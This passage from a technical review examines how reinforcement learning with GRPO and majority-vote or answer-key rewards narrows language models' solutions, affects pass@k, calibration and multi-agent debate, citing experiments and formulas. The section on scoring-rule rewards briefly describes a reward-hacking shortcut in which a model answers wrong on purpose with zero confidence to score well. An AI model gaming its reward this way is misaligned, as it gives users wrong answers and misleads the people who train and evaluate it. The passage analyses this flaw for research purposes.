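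$$\frac{d}{dt}\log\frac{p_i}{p_j}=p_i(r_i-\bar r)-p_j(r_j-\bar r).$$

Two correct outcomes both earn 1, and the average reward is Z, so this becomes

$$\frac{d}{dt}\log\frac{p_i}{p_j}=(1-Z)(p_i-p_j).$$

The model samples the more common correct solution more often and so reinforces it more often, which widens its lead even though both solutions earn the same reward. Suppose a model gives correct solution A 40% of the time, correct solution B 20% and a wrong answer 40%. Solving the equations exactly shows that these probabilities change as follows.

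| Accuracy | Solution A | Solution B | Ratio of A to B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 40% | 20% | 2.0 |
| 83% | 60.1% | 22.5% | 2.7 |
| 99% | 88.2% | 10.8% | 8.1 |
| 99.9% | 95.9% | 4.0% | 24 |

Solution B becomes more likely at first, because training shifts probability from the wrong answer to both correct solutions. It becomes less likely later, once the wrong answer has little probability left.

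For solutions with equal rewards, the ratio grows more slowly as the model improves, because the factor 1 − Z shrinks toward zero. In the example, going from 99% to 99.9% accuracy takes about eight times as much training as reaching 99% did. Sinha and colleagues therefore go too far for such solutions when they call this collapse inevitable and describe the ratio as growing exponentially. With a KL penalty, equally rewarded solutions keep their original ratio at the optimum, so A would stay at twice B, by the closed form given earlier. But many developers leave the penalty out, as Lochab and colleagues do throughout their analysis.

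One experiment tested the mechanism on a policy small enough to observe in full. The policy chose among 20 outputs, three of them correct, and was trained with GRPO for 300 steps, five times from each of three starting points. When the correct outputs started in the ratio 4:2:1, the most common one came to dominate the other two in every run. The final entropy among the correct outputs was 16% of its maximum, which corresponds to one output holding roughly 96% of their combined probability. With a more even starting ratio of 1.5:1.2:1, the same output still dominated in all five runs, and the final entropy was 32% of its maximum, which corresponds to about 90% on one output.

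The runs that started from exact equality collapsed too. One output came to dominate in three of them, and each of the other two dominated in one. A random group rarely contains three equally likely outputs in equal numbers, so one gets slightly ahead by chance, and the drift then enlarges its lead. In all these runs, the total probability of a correct output stayed high, so a developer who tracked only accuracy would have seen nothing wrong.

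Lochab and colleagues describe the last stage as irreversible because a solution whose probability is far below one over the group size almost never appears in a group. A solution with a 1% probability appears in 7.7% of groups of eight. If it is correct, it is rewarded when it appears because answers are checked against the answer key, and the reward is large if the rest of the group is wrong. A majority-vote reward would instead lower its probability further.

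Training can also favour solutions that can be reached in more ways. Sinha and colleagues built a grid with two end points that earned the same reward, one reachable by 35 paths and the other by 7. A policy trained with GRPO reached both early in training, but ended up at the first nearly 100% of the time, even with a bonus for randomness. Wang and colleagues defended self-consistency by arguing that a right answer can usually be reached by many routes. When there are several right answers, the same effect favours the one with the most routes, so an unusual proof that works in only one way starts at a disadvantage against a routine calculation with dozens of variants.

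Language models trained with GRPO can also miss most of the valid answers to a question. On HypoSpace, a benchmark whose questions each have a known set of valid answers, Sinha and colleagues found that models trained with GRPO produced 16% of the valid causal graphs, 32% of the valid three-dimensional reconstructions and 9.5% of the valid Boolean programs. They report no figures for the untrained model, so some of this poor coverage may predate training. Models trained with a modified reward produced between 44% and 90% of the valid answers, which suggests that the model was capable of producing many of the missing ones.

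### Groups that miss the rare solution

A model can reinforce only the solutions that turn up in its samples. Plyusov, Gorbatovski and colleagues (2026), in *F-GRPO*, calculate how often an update strengthens common solutions while missing a rare one. GRPO changes the model only if a group contains both right and wrong responses. Let μ be the total probability of a correct response, τ the probability of the rare correct solution and N the group size. The chance that a group changes the model but doesn't contain the rare solution is

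$$(1-\tau)^N-(\mu-\tau)^N-(1-\mu)^N.$$

Here (1 − τ)^N is the chance that the rare solution is missing, and the other terms subtract the groups that are entirely right or entirely wrong. Very small groups often produce no update and very large groups usually include the rare solution, so the risk is greatest at sizes in between. Most developers use these sizes because large groups take a lot of compute.

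Failing to sample a correct solution can do harm even when the update is an improvement overall, because some of the probability that the sampled correct solutions gain can come from correct solutions that weren't sampled. Plyusov and colleagues simulated a policy with 128,000 possible answers, 10,000 of them correct. The total probability of a correct answer rose at every group size, but at intermediate sizes it ended up concentrated on far fewer answers.

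They then trained Qwen2.5-7B, an open model, on mathematics with five group sizes. The second column below applies the formula to a hypothetical case in which half of all responses are correct and 5% use the rare solution. The other columns show their measurements, averaged over six mathematics benchmarks and over three tests of other skills (following instructions, logic puzzles and science questions).

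| Group size | Chance of a miss (constructed case) | Mathematics, pass@1 | Mathematics, pass@256 | Other skills, pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | | 10.9% | 70.5% | 70.7% |
| 2 | 45% | 36.2% | 75.0% | 67.3% |
| 4 | 71% | 36.4% | 71.1% | 59.7% |
| 8 | 66% | 37.3% | 64.1% | 55.9% |
| 16 | 44% | 38.4% | 67.5% | 55.7% |
| 32 | 19% | 39.2% | 70.1% | 61.7% |

Pass@256 in mathematics falls and then recovers as groups grow, roughly as expected from the formula. However, the formula applies to a single question and can't be used to predict where the low point will be. Plyusov and colleagues also took a fixed set of correct solutions that were improbable under the untrained model and measured their probability under the trained models. It fell at every group size, with the smallest drop at 2 and the largest at 8.

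With groups of two, training more than tripled the accuracy of a single response and also raised pass@256 in mathematics above the untrained model's level. Higher accuracy therefore doesn't always come with narrowing. Plyusov and colleagues attribute the result to how rarely such small groups produce an update. That can't be the whole explanation, because the model's single-response accuracy was only 1.1 points below that of the model trained with groups of eight. On the other skills, every trained model did worse than the untrained one at 256 attempts.

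### Losing whole problems

Pass@k, the chance that at least one of k responses is correct, doesn't depend on which method a response uses. If a model drops two of its three correct methods for a problem and uses the third every time, its pass@k on that problem goes up. Pass@k falls only if the model becomes less likely to solve some problems. Competition among correct solutions to one problem therefore can't lower pass@k by itself, although Lochab and colleagues offer it as an explanation for such declines.

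Suppose a test has two problems, and the base model (the model before reinforcement learning) solves each in 5% of attempts. After training, the model solves one in 90% of attempts and never solves the other.

| Attempts per problem | Base model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 45% |
| 10 | 40.1% | 50% |
| 14 | 51.2% | 50% |
| 64 | 96.2% | 50% |

The trained model is much better for someone who asks only once, but someone who can check answers automatically and make 14 or more attempts would do better with the base model. Without such a check, the extra attempts help little, because a right answer that appears in 5% of responses will often lose a vote among those responses.

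Plyusov and colleagues found this kind of loss in a maze task where only one sequence of moves counted as correct, so the model had no alternative solutions to lose. Pass@k still dropped early in training. At the end of training, GRPO's accuracy ranged across group sizes from 65.6% to 75.8% with one attempt and from 67.3% to 76.9% with 256. The extra attempts raised accuracy so little that the model must have solved most mazes either nearly every time or almost never.

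Rewarding correct answers can still make a model unable to solve a problem it could solve before. If a model trained on a single question with very small steps and unlimited samples, its chance of answering correctly could only rise. Real training uses small groups of samples, so random variation can lower that chance. Training also changes parameters that all questions share, and most tests use problems that were not in the training set. A method that the model uses less because it rarely succeeds on the training problems may be the only one that works on a test problem, as in Slocum and colleagues' example of geometry problems that need coordinates.

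Training on one problem may harm a model's reasoning on others by changing the words it tends to use. GRPO gives every token in a wrong response the same negative score, including a "wait" or "however" that began a sensible second attempt. In *Low-probability Tokens Sustain Exploration in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Reward*, Huang, Xu and colleagues (2025) found that GRPO suppressed such words where the model had been giving them a low probability. Rewarding randomness in general made irrelevant words such as "cost" more common, and training collapsed sooner. Words that open a new line of reasoning occur in solutions to all sorts of problems, so losing them could make many problems harder. That remains a conjecture, because a fall in their use during training doesn't establish that it made the model unable to solve any particular problem.

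### Base models that overtake trained ones

The best-known evidence that models stop solving some problems altogether after RLVR comes from Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*. They compared models before and after RLVR, drawing up to 1,024 responses per problem. In mathematics, they tested Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5 models with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters on six benchmarks, from GSM8K's grade-school problems to AIME 2024. They also tested programming models and a model that reads diagrams.

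The trained models were ahead at k = 1. As k grew into the tens or hundreds, the base models caught up and overtook them. On Minerva, a set of quantitative science problems, the 32-billion-parameter base model was about nine points ahead at k = 128. Oat-Zero-7B and DAPO-32B, two models known for strong AIME results, started nearly 30 points ahead of their base models on AIME 2024, but they too eventually fell behind.

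Yue and colleagues also list which problems each model solved. On AIME 2024, the 7-billion-parameter base model solved 23 of the 30 problems at least once. Its trained version solved 19, all among those 23. On part of a programming benchmark, the starting model solved 23 problems and the trained one solved 20, including one the starting model had missed. A model may still be able to solve a problem it missed, since a model with a success rate of one in a thousand has a 36% chance of failing 1,024 times in a row.

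To track the change over time, they trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO on 2,000 competition problems and tested it on those and 821 others.

| Training steps | Training problems, pass@1 | Training problems, pass@256 | Other problems, pass@1 | Other problems, pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9% | 67.2% | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 26.1% | 66.3% | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 33.6% | 65.3% | 27.1% | 66.6% |
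| 450 | 42.5% | 64.3% | 28.3% | 63.9% |

On the 821 other problems, the first 150 steps raised single-response accuracy by 14.9 points and lowered pass@256 by 0.8. The next 300 steps raised accuracy by another 3.2 points and lowered pass@256 by another 4.4. A developer who stopped after the first 150 steps would therefore have kept most of the accuracy gain and avoided most of the fall in pass@256. The total fall of 5.2 points is a net loss of about 43 problems.

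Not every training method caused a loss. Yue and colleagues compared six reinforcement-learning algorithms, whose pass@256 on the 821 problems ranged from 67.0% to 69.7%. Three of the six scored slightly above the base model's 69.1%. The claim that base models consistently score higher at large k is accurate for the released models they tested, but not for all of their own training runs.

They checked whether the trained models had simply become less random. Raising the sampling temperature until a trained model's entropy matched its base model's improved pass@k a little, but not enough to match the base model. The evidence on the KL penalty is conflicting. In their runs, a penalty with a weight of 0.001 left pass@1 about the same and made pass@128 much worse. In Plyusov and colleagues' experiments with groups of eight, a penalty with a tuned weight raised pass@256 in mathematics from 64.1%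 to 72.0% and barely changed pass@1. Both results are for particular settings, and neither supports a general rule.

### Lucky guesses and longer training

One objection to results at large k is that a model may reach the right answer by luck. Every AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so random guessing has a 64% chance of hitting the right one at least once in 1,024 tries. A base model could therefore appear to solve problems it can't reason through.

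Yue and colleagues anticipated this and read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest problems, those that a model solved less than 5% of the time. On GSM8K, the base model and the trained model each solved 25 such problems. The base model had at least one valid line of reasoning on 24 of them, and the trained model on 23. For AIME 2024, they first removed 12 problems that the model could sometimes answer without any reasoning. Among the hardest that remained, the base model had valid reasoning on five of six, excluding one unclear case, and the trained model on four of six.

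These checks make it unlikely that guessing accounts for most of the base models' success, but they are too small to confirm the size of the gap, since the two models differ by one problem in each. The programming results are better evidence because a program that passes a full set of tests is very unlikely to be a lucky guess, and the base models overtook the trained ones there too.

Yue and colleagues also conclude that training adds no reasoning the base model didn't already have. Part of their evidence is that a base model assigned fairly high probability to its trained version's responses, but they tested this on only two problems, with 16 responses to each. The conclusion also depends on what it means for a model to "have" a line of reasoning. A language model gives some probability to every possible text, so with enough samples it would produce any proof. They acknowledge this and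 limit their claim to practical numbers of samples. But if training raised a solution's chance from one in a million to one in ten, it would give users a solution they couldn't get in practice before, even though the base model could in principle produce it.

Other researchers argue that RLVR extends what a model can solve if developers train for long enough or scale the training carefully. Plyusov and colleagues cite two such papers from 2025: *ProRL*, on prolonged reinforcement learning, and one in which Lifan Yuan and colleagues argue that models learn new skills by combining old ones. Plyusov and colleagues still described the question as open in 2026. Their own model trained with groups of two beat its base model in mathematics even at 256 attempts, which is evidence against a strict ceiling.

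In Yue and colleagues' run, pass@256 fell further the longer training continued, so longer training can't be the remedy on its own. But the run was small, with 450 steps on 2,000 problems of one kind, and Yue and colleagues leave open whether a model trained at a larger scale could overtake the base model. Huang and colleagues kept a 32-billion-parameter model training stably for 3,000 steps by protecting some low-probability words, under conditions where several other methods had collapsed. The methods in these studies differ in too many ways to isolate the effect of training length.

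### How much of the narrowing remains when the reward is right

Under either kind of reward, rare correct methods can become rarer, and the model can lose the ability to solve some problems. Both effects come from maximising reward with small groups and shared parameters. In Yue and colleagues' longest run, the net loss was 5.2 points from the base model's 69.1, or about one in thirteen of the problems that the base model could solve within 256 attempts. In Plyusov and colleagues' comparison of group sizes, the change in mathematics ranges from a loss of 6.4 points to a gain of 4.5. In Karouzos and colleagues' model that skipped imitation, reinforcement learning with an answer key removed only 7% of the variety.

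None of these studies compared its reward with a majority-vote reward. Wilson and colleagues did, but only in short runs. About the same number of problems stayed solvable under both rewards, but training with true labels turned more correct minority answers into majority answers.

The contrast is sharper when the majority is wrong. In the earlier example, the model gave the right answer 40% of the time, and three full updates with a majority-vote reward cut that to 3.2%. With an answer key and the same penalty weight, each update multiplies the right answer's odds by e instead of dividing them by e, so its probability rises to 64.4%, 83.1% and then 93.1%. Both models end up giving one answer more than 90% of the time, so a developer who measured only variety would see a similar decline in both and could not tell which had learned the right answer.

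## Confidence and calibration

A model that gives the same answer every time can still warn its user that the answer may be wrong. The warning is only useful if the model is calibrated, meaning that its confidence matches how often it is right. If C is the model's confidence in an answer, and Z is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, perfect calibration means that

$$\Pr(Z=1\mid C=c)=c$$

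for every c. Of the answers such a model gives with 70% confidence, 70% are correct.

Expected calibration error (ECE) measures how far a model falls short of this. Researchers sort N answers into M bins by confidence, then compare average confidence with accuracy in each bin:

$$\text{ECE}=\sum_{m=1}^{M}\frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\big|\text{acc}(B_m)-\text{conf}(B_m)\big|,$$

where |B_m| is the number of answers in bin m. Suppose a model gives half its answers with 90% confidence and gets 70% of them right, and gives the other half with 50% confidence and gets 50% right. Its ECE is 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0, or 0.10. The result depends on how many bins the researcher uses and where they begin and end, as *Blockwise Advantage Estimation for Multi-Objective RL with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) notes.

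A model that is right 60% of the time and reports 60% confidence for every answer has an ECE of zero, but its confidence doesn't help distinguish its correct answers from its wrong ones. AUROC measures how well confidence separates the two, as the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. A score of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect.

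The Brier score is the average squared difference between confidence and outcome, so it reflects both properties, and lower is better:

$$\text{Brier}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(c_i-z_i)^2.$$

If an answer has probability p of being right and the model reports confidence c, the expected Brier score is p(1 − p) + (c − p)². This is lowest when c = p, so the Brier score is a proper scoring rule, meaning that a model can't improve its expected score by misreporting its chances.

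### Three kinds of confidence

Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, distinguish confidence based on token probabilities, on agreement among samples, and on the figure a model outputs when prompted for its confidence. The three can differ widely on the same question. For example, six of a model's ten solutions might end in A and four in B. The reasoning in each solution has usually determined the final answer before the model writes it, so the answer's tokens may have a probability of 99% in all ten. Agreement among the solutions gives A a confidence of 60%, while the model may output 95% when prompted.

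A majority-vote reward directly encourages samples to agree. If 60% of samples support the favoured answer on each of a set of two-answer questions, and the favoured answer is right on 60% of the questions, the vote share is perfectly calibrated, with an expected Brier score of 0.6 × 0.4² + 0.4 × 0.6² = 0.24. If training then makes all samples for each question give its favoured answer, the favoured answers are still right 60% of the time, but the vote share rises to 100%. The Brier score rises to 0.6 × 0² + 0.4 × 1² = 0.40, and ECE rises from zero to 0.40.

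Training also raises the accuracy of a single sample from 52% (0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4) to 60%.

Suppose the model is also given easier questions, on which 95% of samples agree and the most common answer is right 95% of the time. Before training, the vote share separates the easy questions from the hard ones. After training, it is 100% on both, so it no longer indicates which answers to trust.

### Keeping a 10% answer at 10%

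Calibration matters for minority answers when it applies to the whole distribution of answers. Suppose a model gives three explanations of a fault 60%, 30% and 10% of the time, and in similar cases each is right about as often as the model gives it. Ten samples have a 65% chance of including the third explanation, and fifty have a 99.5% chance. Testing it is worthwhile if the test costs $1 and a correct explanation is worth $20, because the expected return is $2.

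One full update on the majority-vote reward with β = 0.5 cuts the probability of sampling the third explanation to 2.1%, although nothing about the fault has changed. Ten samples now have only a 19% chance of including that explanation, and someone who took 2.1% as the probability that it is correct would expect a return of about 41 cents from the test and skip it.

### When agreement is a good guide

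Even without consensus training, an answer's vote share is an imperfect guide to whether it is correct. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) found a positive correlation between agreement and correctness in all twelve combinations of model and benchmark it tested, but never above 0.6. When at least 80% of samples from GPT-4.1 agreed on the answer to a GPQA science question, the majority was wrong 48% of the time. *When Self-Consistency Backfires* (2026) tested small models on hard science questions. A Llama model's majority answer was right 28.6% of the time in the group of questions where its samples agreed most, less often than in the group where they agreed least.

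Khanbayov and Kurban (2026), in *When Does Consensus Mean Correctness?*, derive when high agreement guarantees a right answer. If the most common wrong answer never has more than 1/L of the total probability of all wrong answers, then no wrong answer can have a vote share above 1/L, leaving aside sampling error. Any answer with a larger share must therefore be right. If errors are spread evenly over three wrong answers, L is 3 and the threshold is one third. If all errors fall on one answer, L is 1 and no level of agreement guarantees that the answer is right.

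For three models that read charts, median L was between 1.33 and 1.50 on cases where the majority was wrong, which corresponds to thresholds of 67% to 75%. Rewarding a wrong majority gives it a growing share of the wrong answers' probability, so L falls toward 1 and the threshold rises toward 100%. When a model was fine-tuned on its own consensus across redrawn versions of the same chart, accuracy fell in all five runs, by varying amounts.

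Written reasoning can also make a model's wrong answers more alike. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, switched reasoning on and off in two Qwen3 models without changing their weights. In all ten comparisons, two randomly chosen wrong answers to the same question were more likely to match with reasoning on. For the 8-billion-parameter model on MATH-500, the chance rose from 38% to 51%. But reasoning also made errors rarer. The share of problems on which fewer than half the samples were right fell from 37% to 14% on average, so the overall benefit of voting barely fell.

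### Calibration before and after training

The best-known early measurement comes from OpenAI's GPT-4 technical report (2023), which plots the model's calibration before and after post-training. On multiple-choice questions from the MMLU benchmark, the pretrained model's probabilities for the options closely matched its accuracy, with an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.007. After post-training, which included RLHF, the ECE was 0.074. RLHF tends to magnify small preferences, which could produce this change by raising the probability of the favoured option without making that option right more often.

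Those plots concern token probabilities. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2023 finding by Tian and colleagues that the confidence RLHF models state in words is better calibrated than their token probabilities. It also cites 2025 work by Leng and colleagues as evidence that models that start out well calibrated tend to become overconfident during reinforcement learning.

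Damani and colleagues used training with an answer key (RLVR) on Qwen2.5-7B, with 20,000 questions adapted from HotpotQA, which requires combining facts from several paragraphs. They removed some of the relevant paragraphs, so the model often lacked the evidence it needed. The expected calibration error (ECE) of its stated confidence fell from 0.53 to 0.37 on the original HotpotQA questions but rose from 0.40 to 0.46 on six other sets of questions.

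The improvement on HotpotQA came from accuracy, which rose from 39.7% to 63.0%, and not from better judgement of which answers were right. The trained model must have reported near-total confidence almost every time. A model that always reports full confidence has an ECE and a Brier score equal to its error rate, and the trained model's scores fit this pattern. Both were 0.37 on HotpotQA, where its error rate was 37%, and 0.46 on the other questions, where its error rate was 46%. Its AUROC was 0.50 in both cases, no better than chance.

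Ma and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B with GRPO on mathematics problems, and its average token-based confidence rose from about 0.88 to over 0.98. On five benchmarks, accuracy rose from 49.0% to 60.4% and ECE fell from 0.311 to 0.248. They argue that calibration still got worse, because a measure restricted to overconfident bins rose from 0.312 to 0.362. This measure can't exceed ECE under the formula they give, so they presumably divided by a different total, and the two figures aren't comparable. Clearer evidence of damage is that AUROC fell from 0.796 to 0.749 for token-based confidence and from 0.609 to 0.532 for stated confidence, so both became worse at separating right answers from wrong ones.

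Label-free training has an additional problem, because its labels depend on the model's own confidence. *When Self-Belief Misleads* (2026) found that the accuracy of majority-vote labels kept falling during training before performance collapsed. Hiding the wrong labels kept training stable. At the extreme, a model that answers 1 to every question, as Shafayat and colleagues' did, has a vote share of 100% and an accuracy near zero, so its ECE is near 1. *Beyond Accuracy* (Huang, 2025) also found that ECE rose steadily when models repeatedly revised their own answers, though only some of the methods tested involved training.

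By contrast, *Post-Training Large Language Models via Reinforcement Learning from Self-Feedback* (2025) reports that rewarding a model for a large probability gap between its two most likely answer tokens improved calibration with no loss of accuracy on grade-school mathematics and multiple-choice questions. The majority answer is usually right on such tests, so raising a model's confidence often brings it closer to the model's true accuracy.

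### Rewards based on scoring rules

A developer with an answer key can reward honest confidence directly. Damani and colleagues' method, reinforcement learning with calibration rewards (RLCR), has the model state a confidence c after its answer and gives it the reward

$$R=z-(c-z)^2,$$

where z is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. If the answer has probability p of being right, honest reporting earns p − p(1 − p) = p² on average. This increases with p, so the model does best by giving the answer most likely to be right and reporting its true chance.

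The first term is essential because, with the Brier term alone, a deliberately wrong answer given with 0% confidence earns a perfect score. *Scaling with Confidence* (2026) calls this shortcut "calibrated but wrong". The choice of scoring rule also matters. If a logarithmic score replaces the Brier term, an answer with a 50% chance of being right earns 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19 on average, while a deliberately wrong answer still earns zero. The model would then earn more by answering wrongly on purpose whenever its best answer had less than about a 65% chance of being right.

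In theory, then, RLCR costs no accuracy. The table compares it with ordinary RLVR, using stated confidence on the question-answering and mathematics tests.

| Study | Test | Accuracy, RLVR | Accuracy, RLCR | ECE, RLVR | ECE, RLCR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Damani and colleagues | HotpotQA | 63.0% | 62.1% | 0.37 | 0.03 |
| Damani and colleagues | Six other sets | 53.9% | 56.2% | 0.46 | 0.21 |
| Damani and colleagues | Mathematics | 72.9% | 72.7% | 0.26 | 0.10 |
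| Ma and colleagues | MATH-500 | 88.0% | 90.2% | 0.11 | 0.05 |
| Ma and colleagues | AIME 2024 | 40.0% | 32.8% | 0.52 | 0.22 |
| Ma and colleagues | Five mathematics sets | 57.4% | 56.5% | 0.37 | 0.14 |
| Ma and colleagues | LiveCodeBench v5 | 32.0% | 26.7% | 0.39 | 0.23 |

The loss of accuracy is under one point in Damani and colleagues' tests on the subjects they trained on, and larger on the hardest tests in Ma and colleagues' experiments. The seven-point drop on AIME 2024 is uncertain because the set is small. The size of the loss also depends on which RLVR result is used for comparison. Asking the RLVR model to state its confidence lowered its average accuracy on the five mathematics sets from 60.4% to 57.4%. RLCR is 3.9 points below the higher figure and 0.9 points below the lower one.

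Ma and colleagues attribute the drop in accuracy to a conflict between the goals of accuracy and calibration. When a model is overconfident but still more confident in its right answers than its wrong ones, changes that make right answers more likely also raise its confidence, while the calibration term pushes confidence down. They therefore apply the correctness reward only to the reasoning and answer tokens, and a separate reward to the confidence tokens. This method averaged 60.8% accuracy with an ECE of 0.128, recovering nearly all of the lost accuracy.

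The learned calibration doesn't always carry over to other subjects. In *TTCL* (Zhang, Peng and colleagues, 2026), a Qwen3-8B model trained with RLCR on mathematics was well calibrated on other competition problems but had an expected calibration error of 0.730 on factual questions.

The optimiser can also make a model poorly calibrated even when the reward is a proper scoring rule. In *Uncalibrated Reasoning*, Bereket and Leskovec (2025) trained Qwen3-4B to predict the probability that disrupting a gene would strongly affect a cell, and rewarded it with the log-likelihood of the experimental result. Training with GRPO gave an ECE of 0.29. Removing GRPO's division by the standard deviation of the rewards lowered this to 0.04, with about the same accuracy.

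A short calculation explains the difference. Suppose the event happens with probability p and the model's predictions cluster closely around q. Raising a prediction slightly changes the reward at a rate of 1/q if the event happens and −1/(1 − q) if it doesn't, so the average push is

$$\frac{p}{q}-\frac{1-p}{1-q},$$

which is zero at q = p. Within a group, all predictions face the same outcome, and the standard deviation of their rewards is proportional to 1/q or 1/(1 − q). Dividing by it cancels both denominators and leaves a push proportional to p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1. This no longer depends on q. If the event is more likely than not, predictions climb to the maximum, whether its true probability is 51% or 99%. GRPO has turned a reward for honest probabilities into a reward for backing the more common outcome.

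Bereket and Leskovec saw this in a simulation, where GRPO drove predictions to the highest or lowest value available. The calculation doesn't carry over directly to RLCR, because responses with different answers have different outcomes. It would apply once every response in a group gave the same answer, which may be one reason Ma and colleagues found that RLCR pushed stated confidence toward the extremes.

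### Stated confidence when the answers have collapsed

Weighting votes by stated confidence can make a minority answer win if the model still gives that answer, but the weights help only if the confidence is informative. If six samples give A with 30% confidence and four give B with 70%, the weighted totals are 1.8 for A and 2.8 for B, so B wins. Damani and colleagues found that weighted voting with a model trained with RLCR beat plain voting on average over seven datasets. Althoubi tried seven weighting methods on eight models without such training, and none of the 280 combinations of method, model and benchmark reliably beat a plain vote.

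Stated confidence can also remain informative when samples agree. In *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (2026), three further samples all agreed with four of a DeepSeek model's nine errors. The model's stated confidence still had an AUROC of 0.92, compared with 0.77 for agreement, though nine errors are too few for a precise estimate.

Zhang and colleagues try to keep a model's confidence calibrated while training it with a majority-vote reward. They reward answers that match the majority, and separately reward the model for stating a confidence close to its answer's vote share. They warn that if the majority answer and the vote share both came from the latest votes, the model could converge on one wrong answer with confidence near 100%. To slow this feedback, they store the model's vote shares from before training and mix in newer ones gradually.

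Qwen3-4B's accuracy on AMC problems rose from 59.4% to 77.8%, while its expected calibration error (ECE) fell from 0.383 to 0.091. Llama-3.1-8B solved no AIME 2025 problems before or after training, but its ECE fell from 0.853 to 0.114. With no correct answers, ECE equals average confidence, so the model's average stated confidence fell from about 85% to 11%. The protection is temporary, however, because new votes keep changing the stored shares, which would eventually reflect a collapsed policy.

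Confidence training also needs examples of questions the model gets wrong. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) tried to teach Gemma 3 4B to state a confidence based on repeated samples. A filter kept only the 1,107 of 2,000 questions on which the majority answer was right. Nearly all of these had a target confidence of 95%, so the model had almost no examples from which to learn to state a lower figure.

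A model can state its confidence accurately even when its answer distribution has collapsed, as happens at RLCR's own optimum. In the example with three explanations, honest reporting gets an expected reward of 0.36 for the first, 0.09 for the second and 0.01 for the third. Without a KL penalty, the best policy always gives the first explanation and reports 60% confidence. Its ECE is zero, and the user is told of the 40% chance of error but never sees the other two explanations. Damani and colleagues acknowledge that a full distribution over possible answers is sometimes more useful than one answer with a confidence, but they consider it generally impractical to list and score every possibility when there are very many.

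## Discussion among several models

Developers can expose a model to other explanations by having it discuss a question with other models. The usual format is multi-agent debate, which has four steps. The participants, called agents, may be different models or copies of one model.

1. Each agent answers the question alone.
2. Each agent receives the others' answers, usually with their reasoning.
3. Each agent answers again and may change its answer. Steps 2 and 3 can repeat for several rounds.
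4. A program takes a majority vote over the final answers.

A correct minority answer can be lost during the discussion, if the models that gave it switch to another answer, or in the vote that follows. The discussion and vote don't change the models' parameters, so another discussion might produce the answer again. But training on the outcome updates the parameters, which can make the loss last.

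### Training on the majority's reasoning

*Self-Improvement of Language Models by Post-Training on Multi-Agent Debate* (Samanta, Magesh and colleagues, 2026) turns debate into a training objective that enforces consensus. In its method, Multi-Agent Consensus Alignment (MACA), three copies of a small model answer a question and revise their answers once. The most common final answer divides the responses into supporting and dissenting ones. The model can then learn to imitate the supporting responses, or receive a GRPO reward for matching the majority. In the two versions that usually worked best, training makes whole supporting responses more likely and dissenting ones less likely. One uses DPO, which pairs every supporting response with every dissenting one, and the other uses KTO, a related method that doesn't need pairs.

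If two copies of the model agree on a wrong answer and the third is right, DPO trains on two pairs, with the correct response rejected in both. A unanimous debate produces no pairs.

The table gives the change in single-response accuracy, in points, for three ways of training on a majority. The first two use a vote on the agents' initial answers, and MACA uses the vote after debate.

| Model | Benchmark | Initial vote, GRPO (as in TTRL) | Initial vote, DPO | MACA with DPO |
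|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2B | MATH | +18.0 | +2.3 | +16.7 |
| Llama-3B | MATH | +5.3 | +3.4 | +12.5 |
| Phi-4B | MATH | +6.1 | +0.1 | +6.9 |
| Llama-8B | MATH | +7.5 | +3.7 | +17.1 |
| Qwen-2B | GSM8K | +24.5 | +15.9 | +23.8 |
| Llama-3B | GSM8K | −22.3 | +1.6 | +3.7 |
| Phi-4B | GSM8K | +4.8 | +5.9 | +7.3 |
| Llama-8B | GSM8K | −13.5 | +12.9 | +18.2 |

With DPO, training on the debate beat training on the initial vote in all eight comparisons. MACA also puts the peers' reasoning into the training prompts, which may account for part of the difference. Majority labels from the debate did about as well as true labels. In debates on MATH, Llama-8B reached 44.8% after GRPO with majority labels and 48.6% with true labels. On GSM8K, it reached 84.2% with majority labels and 83.2% with true labels.

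Samanta and colleagues also report a 22.4-point rise in pass@20 on MATH. This is evidence against the fear that consensus training reduces the number of problems a model can solve, because the samples agreed more often and still included a correct answer for more problems.

However, some of the improvement came from models finishing their answers. Responses could have at most 256 tokens, and the share of Qwen-2B's responses with no readable answer in debates on GSM8K fell from 13.8% to 0.6%. On the four-option science questions of GPQA, the same model improved from 0.5% to 16.8%, still below the 25% expected from guessing. Samanta and colleagues found that the gains persisted without the token limit, so formatting can't explain all of them. But twenty attempts may be too few to reveal a loss, since Yue and colleagues' base models often overtook their trained versions only after tens or hundreds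 of attempts.

### Debate against a plain vote

Choi, Zhu and Li (2025), in *Debate or Vote*, argue that most of the benefit of debate comes from voting on the answer. In their mathematical model, each agent updates its belief about the answer by Bayes' rule after seeing its peers' answers. They prove that, under certain conditions, an agent's belief in the right answer is a martingale, a quantity whose expected value in the next round equals its present value. Under those conditions, discussion changes individual beliefs but doesn't improve them on average.

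In a simplified example, three agents each independently give the right answer 60% of the time. After they see one another's answers, each agent's probability of being right moves halfway toward the fraction of its two peers that were right.

| Peers who were right | Chance of this | Agent's new probability of being right |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 36% | 80% |
| One | 48% | 55% |
| Neither | 16% | 30% |

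The average new probability is still 60% because the peers are right as often as the agent. If they were right 80% of the time, the average would rise to 70%.

A vote on the three initial answers would be right 64.8% of the time. If the agents instead repeated the exchange until all were certain of the same answer, that answer would be right only 60% of the time, because the exchange can't change the average.

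Some measurements fit the theorem. In *The Consistency Illusion* (2026), a standard round of debate among Qwen agents changed majority-vote accuracy by 0.4 points on one dataset and not at all on another.

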